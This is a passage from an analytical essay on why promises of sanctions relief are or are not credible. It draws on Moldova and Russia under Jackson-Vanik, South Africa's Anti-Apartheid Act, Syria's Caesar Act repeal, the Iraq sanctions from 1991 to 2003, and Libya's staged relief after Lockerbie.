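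Moldova's case suggests that a sanction can outlast its purpose even if no one fights to keep it. U.S. presidents had found Moldova in full compliance with the Jackson-Vanik amendment's emigration requirements since 1997, and the country joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, but it remained subject to the amendment until 2012. Its trade with the United States was worth $46.5 million in 2011, so few American firms had reason to press for a change.

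Analysts disagree about how much the delay mattered. A Carnegie Endowment (2002) paper warned that Russians could not believe Bush's pledge to help them join the WTO while the outdated law stayed on the books. Stephen Sestanovich of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the friction was symbolic and had little effect on trade. Both may be right, since a government can learn how hard such laws are to escape even from one that barely affects trade.

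Russia's entry into the WTO in August 2012 finally changed the United States' interests, because keeping the sanction would now visibly hurt American exporters. WTO members have to give one another unconditional normal trade relations, which the amendment forbade. The Senate Finance Committee explained in its report on the repeal bill (2012) that Russia would not have to give American exporters the full benefit of its new commitments while the amendment still applied to it. The committee approved repeal by 24 votes to none.

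Congress attached new sanctions to the same law. Senator Ben Cardin and ten colleagues added penalties for Russians responsible for the detention, abuse or death of Sergei Magnitsky, who had uncovered a criminal conspiracy, and for other gross violations of human rights. The committee rejected a proposal to delay normal trade until Russia stopped sending arms to Syria. The Moscow Times' *Obama Grants Russia Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2012) reported that the package raised tensions with Moscow. The new penalties targeted individuals over a separate grievance, so they broke no promise about emigration. But other governments would see that Congress had made a new demand after Russia met an earlier one.

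### South Africa's five conditions

Congress passed the Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. It banned new American investment in South Africa, oil exports to the country, and imports of its coal, steel and farm products. Section 311 of the Act, *Public Law 99-440* (1986), provided that these measures "shall terminate" if the South African government took five steps.

| Condition | Critics' objection in July 1991 |
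|---|---|
| Free Nelson Mandela and everyone persecuted for their political beliefs or unduly held without trial | More than 800 political prisoners remained |
| End the state of emergency and free those detained under it | None from the African National Congress (ANC) |
| Unban political parties and let people of all races take part in politics | Violence made free political activity impossible |
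| Repeal the Group Areas Act and the Population Registration Act, two of the main apartheid laws | None from the ANC |
| Agree to negotiate in good faith with representatives of the black majority, without preconditions | The talks so far hardly amounted to negotiations |

The president could also suspend sanctions earlier, after South Africa had freed the prisoners, met three of the other four conditions and made substantial progress against apartheid. Congress then had thirty days to stop him by joint resolution. It had no such vote over full termination, so the sanctions could end without its further agreement once South Africa met all five conditions.

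President F. W. de Klerk took office in September 1989 and announced the main reforms in February 1990. When he complained at the White House that September that the sanctions were still in place, President George H. W. Bush pointed to the list of conditions. Pauly counts three that South Africa had not yet fully met. By late June 1991 only the condition on prisoners was still at issue, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Bush ended the Act's sanctions on 10 July.

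Pretoria regarded many of those still in jail as violent criminals, while the ANC regarded them as political prisoners. The Act referred to people persecuted for their beliefs or held without trial, which gave Bush some support for the narrower definition. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Is Expected to Lift S. Africa Sanctions Soon* reported that his administration had decided a process for releasing prisoners was enough. This position was weaker, because the Act required their release. The Los Angeles Times' *South African Regime Must Keep Up Progress* noted that some of the Democrats who had designed the law sided with Mandela.

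In remarks kept by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), Bush told reporters that he "had no flexibility" once South Africa had met the conditions. This position suited Bush, who had opposed the sanctions, and another president could have read the same conditions more strictly. But voting rights were not among the five conditions, so critics who wanted sanctions to continue until black South Africans could vote had to show that one of the five remained unmet. De Klerk thanked Bush for resisting pressure "to shift the goal post".

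The relief was partial. The Johannesburg stock exchange rose to a record, but most South African economists saw the decision as mainly symbolic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Hails Move as Big Step to Acceptance* (1991). The decision left in place an arms embargo, limits on lending by the International Monetary Fund, and measures adopted by 28 American states, 25 counties and 92 cities, many of which refused contracts to companies that did business in South Africa. Only about 100 of the 300 American firms present in 1986 were still there. Ten had left in the previous year, even though they could see that federal relief was coming.

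Trade recovered sooner than investment. The head of a South African trade association told the Los Angeles Times (*Eased Sanctions Will Boost Spirits, but Economy May Be Slow to Respond*) that the United States had since regained its place as the country's largest trading partner. Investors were still waiting to see what economic policy the next government would adopt and whether the violence would subside, so sanctions were not their only worry. Congress repealed nearly all of the 1986 Act in November 1993 through the *South African Democratic Transition Support Act* (1993), which cited Mandela's call for an end to economic sanctions among its reasons.

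### The bomb and apartheid

South Africa faced a second demand throughout these years, to give up its nuclear programme and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pauly finds that for most of the period its leaders saw no gain in doing so, because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. After the Kalahari crisis of 1977, the South African embassy in Washington reported that even a change of heart by Carter would hardly slow the momentum of American pressure. "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty," said Andre Buys, who later led work on the country's nuclear strategy.

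Reagan came close to separating the two demands in 1981, when he told the South African foreign minister, Pik Botha, that he was not insisting on one man, one vote. But he also stopped pressing for the treaty in that meeting, so the episode does not show whether a separate nuclear bargain would have worked. In September 1985, as foreign banks were calling in their loans, a cabinet committee that included the finance minister reviewed the weapons programme and kept it. The next year an American ambassador warned Botha that Congress would allow broader relief only in return for political reform.

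Under the 1986 Act, the ban on nuclear trade would no longer apply if South Africa joined the treaty or accepted inspections of all its peaceful nuclear activities. But the bans on investment, coal and steel depended on the five political conditions, so a government worried about its economy had little to gain from meeting the nuclear conditions.

South Africa also had reasons of its own to keep the bomb, which make Pauly's case harder to prove. Botha told Reagan that uncertainty about the weapon was a valuable deterrent. Inspections would have exposed how the country had bought foreign technology. In February 1987 Pretoria wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency that sanctions and boycotts were an obstacle to joining the treaty. But South African officials had already decided to drag those talks out, so the complaint may have been an excuse. The embassy's reports home are better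 evidence because they were not written to impress a foreign audience.

De Klerk decided to meet both demands together. According to Waldo Stumpf, a senior nuclear official, de Klerk told colleagues soon after taking office that South Africa would become a full democracy and dismantle its nuclear weapons. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, the same day Bush lifted the sanctions. Pauly takes the double concession as evidence that neither step alone would have brought economic relief. This is persuasive for the nuclear step, but it is less clear that political reform alone would have been insufficient, because the five conditions in the Act did not mention nuclear weapons.

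De Klerk still did not trust the sanctioning countries with the whole truth. His government melted down the bombs in secret and told inspectors that it had enriched uranium to weapons grade, but not that it had built weapons. Officials had watched the United Nations destroy Iraq's equipment and feared that it would destroy South Africa's too if they confessed.

### Syria: from licences to repeal

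The Caesar Act required sanctions on foreign firms and people that did significant business with the Syrian government, including in oil and engineering. President Trump signed it in December 2019, during Syria's civil war, and it took effect the following June. According to Just Security, a legal journal, the secretary of state could halt the sanctions temporarily, either by waiving them on national security grounds or by suspending them after certifying that seven conditions had been met.

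Bashar al-Assad's government never met the conditions for lifting the sanctions. Rebels overthrew it in December 2024, and the sanctions then applied to a new government that had fought the old one. Syria therefore shows how quickly a sender can lift sanctions once their original target has gone, but not whether a target will trust a promise of relief.

Sanctions relief for Syria began with measures that officials could withdraw. A client note by the law firm Curtis (2025) lists General Licence 24 in January 2025, General Licence 25 in May and a 180-day suspension of the Caesar Act. A memo from the House Republican Policy Committee records that Secretary of State Marco Rubio waived the Act twice and the administration then asked Congress to repeal it. A trader can deliver a cargo within 180 days, but a company rebuilding a power station would be exposed to sanctions again long before it recovered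 its money.

Congress repealed the Act in the annual defence bill, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Syrian-American groups had spent months lobbying for repeal, and much of the dispute was over whether the sanctions could return. One campaigner told Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, that the final text no longer contained the word "conditions" and had no mechanism for reinstating the sanctions automatically.

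The law contains tests, but they have little force. The president must report to Congress within 90 days, by March 2026, and every 180 days after that. According to Jewish Insider (2025), the subjects include action against the Islamic State group, the protection of minorities, non-aggression towards Israel and the integration of Kurdish-led forces. If Syria falls short in two reporting periods, the president "may consider" sanctions on individuals under powers he already has. Bringing back the Caesar Act itself would take a new law.

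Repeal of the Act should matter most to banks and investors outside the United States. The Belfer Center (2026), at Harvard, judges that uncertainty over the Act's secondary sanctions had discouraged almost every kind of business with Syria, and that repeal reduced this uncertainty. Firms still face licensing rules, compliance checks and other restrictions. When the House passed the bill, the head of the Syrian American Council told The Washington Times (2025) that Syria now had a chance to open its investment channels. Repeal removed one reason for banks to refuse Syrian customers, but it did not give them an incentive to do business in a country just out of a civil war.

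### Who can end the penalty

Writing a sanction into law makes the threat firmer because the president cannot drop the sanction when he tires of it. If the law provides no way to lift the sanction without a new vote, it also weakens the promise of relief, because the legislature that must vote for relief did not make the bargain. The inequality from the first section shows both effects. As before, the target values what it would give up at 4 and puts the harm from the penalty at 10. The other numbers are again invented. Suppose a president would keep a promise of relief nine times in ten, and Congress, deciding independently, would vote for repeal four times in ten. The chance of getting both is 0.36, so *q*, the chance that the target suffers the penalty despite complying, is 0.64.

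| How the sanction can end | *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*)*C* | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president decides alone | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5 | Complies |
| Congress must vote for repeal | 1.0 | 0.64 | 3.6 | Defies |
| The statute ends it on listed conditions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 9 | Complies |

The last row assumes that the president applies the list faithfully. The South African case came close to this, although vague terms such as "good faith" left much to his judgement. A list also has to be acceptable to the target. The five conditions amounted to dismantling apartheid, and P. W. Botha's government refused them for years even though they were clear. Congress's list could not bind the states and cities that had their own sanctions.

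Such a list of conditions is hard to draft, partly because legislators write it when they are angriest at the target. *The Complex Road to Undoing Sanctions Regimes* (2025), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, also describes a trade-off between clarity and flexibility. Precise conditions reassure the target, but they can oblige the sender to lift sanctions on a target that has met them as written and done something else alarming.

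There is still a serious case for leaving the decision with Congress. Nixon fought the Jackson–Vanik amendment and Reagan vetoed the Anti-Apartheid Act, so in both disputes the firm threat came from legislators. By late 1989 De Klerk was telling his cabinet that South Africa could hold out for another ten or fifteen years, but that sanctions and violence would continue if it did. Bush gave more credit to De Klerk's character, but conceded that he could not say sanctions had no effect.

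Legislators may also be right to distrust a concession that the target can reverse. If Congress had repealed Jackson–Vanik in 1979, when more than 51,000 Jews left the Soviet Union, it would have had to pass a new law to respond when fewer than a thousand left in 1984. Regular review kept that leverage while letting ordinary trade resume once emigration was free. This is a good argument for conditional relief during the first years of compliance, but a much weaker one for 2011, when Russia had complied for seventeen years.

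Relief that Congress enacts can also last longer than relief from a president. A new administration can cancel a licence in a day, but it would need a majority in both houses to restore the Caesar Act. *Strengthening the Economic Arsenal* (Rosenberg and Tama, 2019) argues that Iran and Cuba offered less because President Obama could not promise them that major sanctions laws would be repealed. A 2017 sanctions law gave Congress more power over relief. Rosenberg and Tama advise officials to consult congressional leaders while still negotiating with a target. Kissinger did so in 1974 and reached a detailed agreement with Jackson, but he later admitted to aides that he had paid too little attention to the bill that limited Soviet credits.

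## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: sanctions that compliance could not end

In the American cases, Congress could withhold relief that a president had promised. The United Nations Security Council imposed the sanctions on Iraq, and one government on the Council could block relief even if the other fourteen members wanted it. The Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Saddam Hussein's army invaded Kuwait. An American-led coalition expelled the army early in 1991. The Council then kept the sanctions in place, but now to make Iraq disarm.

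### The bargain in Resolution 687

The UN Security Council set the terms in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, passed on 3 April. Paragraphs 8 to 13 required Iraq to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the factories that made them. Iraq also had to hand over any material usable in nuclear weapons, declare everything within fifteen days and accept long-term monitoring. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect the nuclear ones.

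In paragraph 22, the Council promised that the ban on buying Iraqi goods would "have no further force or effect" once it had approved a scheme to compensate victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed these steps. This relief mattered most, because Iraq depended on oil sales. According to Pauly, Iraq had imported 70 percent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals before the invasion.

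The ban on selling goods to Iraq had a vaguer test. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", including its compliance with all the Council's resolutions. Those resolutions also dealt with missing Kuwaitis, stolen property and terrorism.

None of these measures had an expiry date, so they would continue until the Council voted to end them. Any Council decision on sanctions needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). Any one of the five can therefore block new sanctions, and can also veto the lifting of sanctions that have no end date.

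The promise in paragraph 22 was therefore only as credible as the least willing permanent member's commitment to it. Suppose that four of the five members were certain to honour it and the fifth had a one-in-ten chance of doing so. Then *q*, the chance that Iraq suffers the penalty despite complying, is at least 0.9. If sanctions were certain to continue when Iraq defied them, and the penalty was 10 as in earlier examples, complying would be worth at most (1 − 0.9) × 10 = 1, so a target that valued its weapons at 4 would keep them.

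### Signals that Saddam had to go

Within seven weeks of the resolution, the energy newsletter MEES reported in *US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions* (20 May 1991) that Washington and London had again said they would maintain the sanctions until Saddam was out of power. The resolution did not mention this condition. Robert Gates, whom President George H. W. Bush had just nominated to run the CIA, explained the American position.

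Iraq received mixed signals about when the sanctions would end. According to Pauly, the American and British position in 1994 was to wait until inspectors had verified complete disarmament, as the written terms required. France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions gradually as Iraq complied.

In her *Policy Speech on Iraq* (March 1997), Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. She said Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with every relevant resolution, and she found the evidence overwhelming that Saddam's intentions "will never be peaceful". She said that a change of government could lead to a change in American policy, and that Washington would then open a dialogue with the "successor regime". Even that government would have to satisfy the United States on human rights, terrorism and its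 military ambitions.

Iraq's ambassador complained to the Council the next day in the *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*. He contrasted Albright's words with paragraph 22 and claimed she had admitted to a covert plan to settle accounts with Iraq through the UN. He was right about Iraqi exports, but he left out paragraph 21, which let the Council keep the ban on sales to Iraq because of the government's wider conduct. Albright's position therefore had a legal basis for part of the sanctions.

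In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to seek the overthrow of Saddam's government. A leader cannot meet a demand for his own removal and then benefit from sanctions relief. Pauly therefore treats the years after 1998 as a different kind of failure, caused partly by the size of the demand. He suspects that by then the sanctions may have served mainly to keep Iraq weak.

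Even a president who wanted to offer relief would have struggled to deliver it. Pauly quotes Lee Feinstein, a State Department official at the time, recalling a "hostile Congress" that would have attacked any drastic loosening of sanctions. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said that its biggest problem was persuading the Iraqis to cooperate. His strategy could work only if sanctions would really end once Iraq had disarmed, and he thought lifting them would do American leaders too much political damage.

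### What Iraq destroyed and what it hid

After the war, Saddam at first wanted to restart uranium enrichment. He soon changed his mind because breaking Resolution 687 could lead to renewed war. He ordered his officials to destroy the banned weapons and cover up the programmes behind them. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, a senior figure in those programmes, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration to write only about "the activities that are known already".

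In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, violating the resolution's requirement of international supervision. Officials also destroyed records that could have shown what had happened to the weapons. In 2004 the CIA reviewed the episode using captured documents and interviews. Pauly reports that the CIA concluded that, without those records, Iraq could not prove it had destroyed the weapons, though it had.

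Iraqi officials worked hard to hide secrets they thought were safe, but gave way when inspectors already had evidence. American officials called this pattern "cheat and retreat". At Rashdiya, Iraq's centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica with no detectable enriched uranium. But Iraq admitted its plans for a centrifuge plant at Al-Furat when inspectors confronted it. At Al-Atheer, a site for nuclear weapons research, inspectors said they would destroy eight buildings unless Iraq gave better answers, and Saddam let them destroy the buildings.

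Pauly attributes Iraq's concealment to fear of what the Security Council would do with new information. A confession might give Washington a pretext for attack and embarrass the governments that had defended Iraq. In May 1995 Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, argued for admitting to a past biological weapons programme, because UNSCOM's latest report had left open a question on which France and Russia could not defend Iraq. Kamil warned against revealing that Iraq had loaded the agents into warheads. In July Iraq admitted the programme but denied having loaded the agents into warheads.

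On 7 August Kamil fled to Jordan, where he told UN inspectors and American intelligence officers about the warheads and a rushed attempt to build a nuclear bomb before the Gulf War. Iraqi officials worked out what he knew and confessed to all of it. They also packed documents and equipment into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on his chicken farm, and hinted to inspectors that they should look there.

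The CIA later judged this a genuine, if face-saving, attempt to come clean, and found that major concealment had ended in 1995. But at the time it made matters worse, because the papers revealed a larger biological weapons effort than the UN had suspected. Western analysts concluded that Iraq was a skilled deceiver that told the truth only when caught. UNSCOM began investigating how Iraq hid things, and asked more often to enter military sites and Saddam's palaces. In 1997 inspectors still could not account for all of Iraq's missiles. According to Albright, Ekéus thought it highly likely that Iraq had kept a working force of Scud missiles, probably with chemical or biological warheads.

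### "Sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors"

Saddam recorded many of his meetings, and coalition forces captured the recordings in 2003. Pauly uses the recordings to examine what Iraq's leaders told one another about sanctions relief while they were deciding whether to comply.

In August 1991, four months after the resolution, Saddam complained that concessions earned nothing. "I have given them everything," he said, and the Americans had given "not even a piece of bread" in return. The complaint was premature, because inspections had barely begun, and partly false, because Iraq was still hiding its biological programme and much of its nuclear work.

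Iraq nevertheless kept trying for relief. In November 1993 it accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years as a breach of its sovereignty. The CIA found that Baghdad hoped this would end the sanctions at once. When it did not, Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait in October 1994, telling his advisers that the "clear objective" was to have the sanctions lifted. He hoped that France, China and Russia would use the crisis to win Iraq relief. The United States held the coalition together, and he withdrew the troops.

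Early in 1995 Aziz predicted that once the Americans ran out of technical and legal excuses, they would refuse relief for political reasons. By the following winter, after the chicken farm disclosures, this was a common view in Saddam's circle. One vice-president told Saddam that lifting the export ban had become "a mere political issue", and another thought the approaching American election ruled it out. Saddam several times described Iraq's choice as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

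The remark means that *p* and *q* are both 1 in the earlier inequality, the case in which no penalty is large enough. The inspections also put Saddam at risk, because the inspectors wanted access to his security apparatus and asked for lists of facilities that could also serve as lists of targets. Saddam could therefore prefer defiance even though he no longer had the weapons the Council wanted him to give up.

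On 5 August 1998 Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating with inspectors. It relented in November under threat of attack, then reversed itself again. The inspectors left on 16 December, and American and British air strikes began the next day. At a meeting shortly before the break, Saddam said Iraq had carried out 95 percent of the resolutions in about three years and might spend another ten on the last 5 percent without result. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he told his advisers. He expected bombing and chose it over further compliance. The August announcement came two months before the Iraq Liberation Act, so the Act confirmed Saddam's existing belief that compliance would not end the sanctions.

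### Concealment, Iran and what the postwar findings settle

A simpler account is that the Council kept the sanctions because Iraq lied. Its declarations were incomplete for at least four years, and it had destroyed the evidence that might have corrected them. Lifting the export ban in 1994 would have rewarded a government that was still denying a biological weapons programme. Inspectors never certified that Iraq had finished the steps in paragraphs 8 to 13, so nobody can know whether the United States would have vetoed relief if they had.

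The order of events favours this account for the early years. Kamil gave his instruction to hide things in the spring of 1991, when, by the CIA's assessment, Iraqi leaders expected both inspections and sanctions to end quickly. Doubt that sanctions would be lifted therefore cannot explain their early lies, but fear of punishment for what a confession would reveal can, as can Saddam's early hope of rebuilding the programmes. Distrust of the promise of relief explains much more after 1995, when Iraq had disclosed most of what it had hidden and found the Council more suspicious than before.

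Another explanation is that Saddam kept the world unsure about his weapons to deter Iran, Israel and rebels at home. Pauly finds no new evidence for this, and one of the recordings counts against it. In November 1995 Aziz told Saddam that the world now had proof that Iraq had made 200 biological bombs, and that "we must prove that they have been destroyed". A government trying to preserve ambiguity would have had little reason to look for such proof. Still, the recordings cannot rule the motive out. Saddam may have kept it from his advisers, or welcomed the effect on Iran without planning it.

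Compliance may also have been too damaging to Saddam at home. In the foreword to Chaitkin's *Negotiation and Strategy*, Bruce Jones and Richard Gowan argue that American and British demands for "full compliance" created an impasse, because Saddam believed he could not comply without losing respect and surrendering power. Chaitkin adds that the leadership profited from the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy humanitarian goods, because Iraq chose its own customers and demanded payoffs from them. Pauly accepts that Saddam's circle escaped much of the hardship, but the recordings show them looking hard for a way to end the sanctions. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* he also notes that Saddam conceded more once he learned how much the inspectors knew. If Saddam had mainly feared looking weak, learning this would not have made those concessions easier.

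Postwar findings established that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons by the early 1990s and that the missile force Ekéus suspected did not exist. It remains unclear what Saddam would have done after sanctions ended. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme, at first thought the cover-up was meant to let Iraq restart the programme later. By 1993, with the machinery gone, he thought it had become more a reaction to foreign pressure. Albright's warning that Iraq would resume its programmes if freed from sanctions and scrutiny was therefore reasonable, although the Council had planned to continue monitoring after lifting the export ban.

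### The offer of a renewable suspension

On 17 December 1999, a year after the inspectors left, the Council passed Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with a new inspection body, UNMOVIC, and set out a new route to relief. First, UNMOVIC and the IAEA had to report that their monitoring was fully operational. Iraq then had to cooperate "in all respects" for 120 days. If it did, and the Council had agreed on financial controls, the Council intended to suspend the bans on civilian trade for 120 days at a time.

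Iraq could lose this relief much more easily than it could get it. If the head of either agency reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the suspension would end on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise. After a favourable report, the Council would still have to vote for the suspension and vote again to renew it, and the United States could veto it each time. Each suspension would last four months, so a company thinking of investing in an Iraqi oilfield could not have counted on relief for longer than that.

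The Security Council also had not finished defining what Iraq had to do. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* points out that the Council left the meaning of "key remaining disarmament tasks" and "cooperated in all respects" for later discussion. The resolution required each task to be "clearly defined and precise", but inspectors would draw up the list only after starting work in Iraq.

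The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) records the debate on the resolution, on which China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained. Britain's representative saw "clear, logical steps" out of sanctions, while France's called the criteria for relief ambiguous. China's representative asked why Iraq would comply if it saw no prospect of relief, and wanted sanctions suspended automatically after a favourable report. The American representative replied, in effect, that Iraq's record did not entitle it to the benefit of the doubt.

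Iraq kept the inspectors out. Aziz said that sanctions had been enough and that "to have inspectors as well had been too much". The resolution also gave Baghdad less reason to readmit them, because it removed the ceiling on oil sales under the oil-for-food programme whether or not inspectors returned. The UN still controlled the money from those sales.

Saddam readmitted inspectors in November 2002, under threat of invasion. Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain this, since there was probably nothing Saddam could have done by then to avoid war. In March 2003 President George W. Bush privately maintained that American troops would enter Iraq even if Saddam left the country. The Council lifted the general trade sanctions that May, after the invasion had removed Saddam from power. Hudáková and colleagues still listed the Iraq sanctions as partly in force in 2021.

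### Expiry dates after Iraq

*Terminating Security Council Sanctions* (Boon, 2014) quotes two sanctions scholars who trace the demand for expiry dates on UN sanctions directly to Iraq, where sanctions "continued indefinitely" and the United States would not consider easing them. A Security Council working group debated expiry dates for more than two years without reaching agreement. The United States and Britain feared that expiry dates would weaken their leverage, because a target might expect to get away with doing less. China, France and Russia answered that the Council could extend the sanctions if the target failed to comply.

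The rule decides who benefits when the permanent members disagree.

| Rule | If the Council cannot agree | Who can force that result alone |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry date, as in Resolution 687 | Sanctions continue | A permanent member that opposes relief |
| Suspension for 120 days, as in Resolution 1284 | Sanctions return | A permanent member that opposes relief |
| Expiry after twelve months | Sanctions lapse | A permanent member that opposes the sanctions |

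Boon finds that the third rule became the most common, especially for sanctions meant to manage civil wars. Sanctions over terrorism and weapons proliferation have tended to stay indefinite, so the Council has mostly not applied the lesson of Iraq to similar cases. Boon suggests a default term of twelve months for sanctions over internal conflicts and a clear justification for anything open-ended. She also wants concrete, achievable benchmarks for lifting the sanctions.

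An expiry date does little for the target if the Council renews sanctions out of habit. In December 2013 the Council extended its sanctions on Liberia for another year, a decade after the peace agreement they supported. Most observers thought the sanctions had achieved their purpose, but by then the Council was using them to supervise the country's reconstruction. Benchmarks such as better government or police reform make repeated renewal easy, because a country can always make more progress on them.

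Expiry dates can also end sanctions that most of the Council wants to keep. Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* warned that the arms embargoes on South Sudan and Libya, both due to expire in May 2025, were at particular risk as divisions in the Council grew.

A twelve-month limit in Resolution 687 would have brought the sanctions up for renewal in April 1995. France or Russia could then have ended them or, more likely, demanded some easing in exchange for renewal. Either would have strengthened Iraq's belief that cooperation would bring relief. But in April 1995, four months before Kamil's defection, Iraq was still hiding its biological warheads. Annual expiry carries less risk of rewarding hidden violations when outsiders can see whether the target has met the demands, such as freeing prisoners or holding an election.

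China's 1999 proposal is better suited to weapons that can be hidden. If a favourable report from inspectors suspended the sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them, a single veto could not block relief. A target still hiding weapons would have to deceive the inspectors to get relief, so they would come under heavy pressure from both sides. Aziz thought this was already happening in 1995, when he told Saddam that the Americans were pressing Ekéus "more than he can stand".

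## Libya, 1999 to 2011: relief in stages, then intervention

Libya escaped UN sanctions during the years when Iraq could not. The Security Council had imposed them in 1992, after the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents with blowing up Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. The bomb killed 270 people, 189 of them American. The two governments wanted Libya to hand over the agents, accept responsibility, compensate the families, help the investigation and renounce terrorism. The Council banned flights and arms sales to Libya, and in 1993 froze Libyan assets abroad.

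American sanctions were older and wider than the UN's. They had blocked most trade since 1986, and a 1996 law threatened foreign companies that invested in Libyan oil. For much of this time Libya could do little to end them. Pauly thinks that from 1986, when American aircraft bombed one of Muammar Qaddafi's homes, until about 1998, the United States wanted Qaddafi's government to fall. A senior Libyan official later said that Libya had tried to offer up its nuclear weapons programme before the UN sanctions began, but had met with little enthusiasm.

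### Suspension, then termination

By 1998 the UN sanctions were weakening, and African governments had decided to defy the flight ban. That August the United States and Britain offered to let Scottish judges try the two agents in the Netherlands, and to suspend the UN sanctions once Libya handed the agents over. American sanctions would stay until Libya gave up its nuclear, chemical and missile programmes. Pauly sees this as a case of disentangling demands, because Libya could now get relief for settling one dispute.

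Libya spent seven months asking for clarifications, according to *Dealing with a “Rogue State”* (2007) by Schwartz, a State Department lawyer who took part in the negotiations. Among other things, Libya obtained a written assurance from the UN secretary-general that nobody would use the two men "to undermine the Libyan regime". Libya handed the two men over in April 1999.

The Council had resolved to restore the sanctions after ninety days if Libya did not meet the remaining demands. But the sanctions would not return automatically, and the Council never restored them, although Libya left those demands unmet for more than three years. By contrast, the suspension the Council offered Iraq later in 1999 would have lapsed unless the Council voted to renew it.

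The table shows what Libya did before each step and what it got in return.

| Relief | What Libya had done | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Handed over the two suspects | Suspension of UN sanctions |
| September 2003 | Renounced terrorism, accepted responsibility for its officials' actions, promised to help investigators and set aside $2.7 billion for the families | Termination of UN sanctions |
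| February 2004 | Announced its disarmament in December 2003 and joined the chemical weapons treaty in January | Permission for Americans to travel to Libya, and for oil companies with old holdings there to discuss returning |
| April 2004 | Continued dismantling its weapons programmes | Permission for most American business, and an end to the threat against foreign oil investors |
| September 2004 | Largely finished dismantling them | An end to most remaining economic sanctions, and the release of about $1 billion in frozen assets |
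| June 2006 | Gave assurances that it would not support terrorism | Removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, which ended most of the remaining restrictions |

Hudáková and colleagues credit the conditional suspension with getting Libya to meet the Council's demands on terrorism. American sanctions probably helped too. Washington had made clear that it would not consider lifting them until Libya satisfied the UN, so Libya still had a strong reason to comply after the UN suspended its own sanctions.

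France nearly blocked the end of the sanctions at the last moment. It had already told the UN that Libya had met its demands over the 1989 bombing of a French airliner. But when it saw how much the Lockerbie families would receive, it threatened a veto unless Libya paid more to the French victims' families. Libya agreed. The Council ended the sanctions on 12 September 2003 by 13 votes to none, with France and the United States abstaining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Abstains as U.N. Lifts Libya Sanctions* (2003).

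American relief was quick at first, then slow. Libya had largely disarmed by September 2004 but stayed on the terrorism list for another 21 months. One reported reason for the delay was an alleged Libyan plot to kill the Saudi crown prince. *Libya* (Blanchard 2009), a report for the US Congress, records complaints by Libyan officials that they had not received what they were promised. Schwartz thought the gradual approach helped win over the American public, but might lead other governments to expect Washington to be slow and grudging in rewarding their concessions.

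### Compensation released in stages

Lawyers for the Lockerbie families negotiated directly with Libya, and in October 2002 they reached a settlement that surprised the American government. Libya would put $10 million per victim into an escrow account. Each family would receive $4 million when UN sanctions ended, $4 million when the main American economic sanctions ended, and $2 million when Libya came off the terrorism list.

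If Washington did not act within eight months, each family would receive only $1 million more, for a total of $5 million, and Libya could reclaim $1.35 billion, half its money. The families, until then among the strongest supporters of sanctions, therefore stood to gain $5 million each from American relief. The arrangement also protected Libya if relief never came. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Libya seeks sanctions' end with Lockerbie settlement* reported the Libyan foreign minister's public warning in August 2003 that Libya would pay only half if the sanctions and the terrorism listing remained.

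Schwartz suggests that Libya and the families saw the deadline differently. Libya apparently hoped it would push the families to press for relief. The families seem to have thought it would push Libya to meet Washington's conditions in time, because after the deadline they would have nothing more to gain from relief and could become powerful opponents of it.

Libya extended the deadline twice in 2004, and each family received its second $4 million after the economic sanctions ended that September. Lawyers and American negotiators then won another extension, to April 2005, for the last condition, Libya's removal from the US terrorism list. Libya was still on the list that month, and its central bank took back the final instalment, worth more than $500 million. When the United States removed Libya from the list in June 2006, Libya maintained that it no longer owed the money.

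The families' fears about the deadline proved right, but Libya suffered too. Some families and members of Congress tried to delay a new American embassy in Tripoli and the confirmation of an ambassador. Congress barred aid to Libya and, in January 2008, made it easier for victims of terrorism to seize Libyan assets. American companies doing business with Libya risked being drawn into the lawsuits. In August 2008 the two governments agreed on a general settlement. By the end of October, Libya's side of the settlement had produced $1.5 billion for American claims, including $536 million for the last Lockerbie payment.

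It is hard to tell how much the families' stake influenced American policy. The State Department had told them in July 2002 that their settlement would not affect decisions on sanctions, and the weapons bargain soon gave the government a better reason to ease them. Some families still objected, and in 2006 one group bought a newspaper advertisement accusing President Bush of betraying murdered Americans for the oil industry. Schwartz nevertheless reports very little opposition to the final step, and families who expected to be paid had less reason to resist it. But the payments gave them no similar reason to oppose sanctions returning later.

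### How Washington and London reassured Qaddafi

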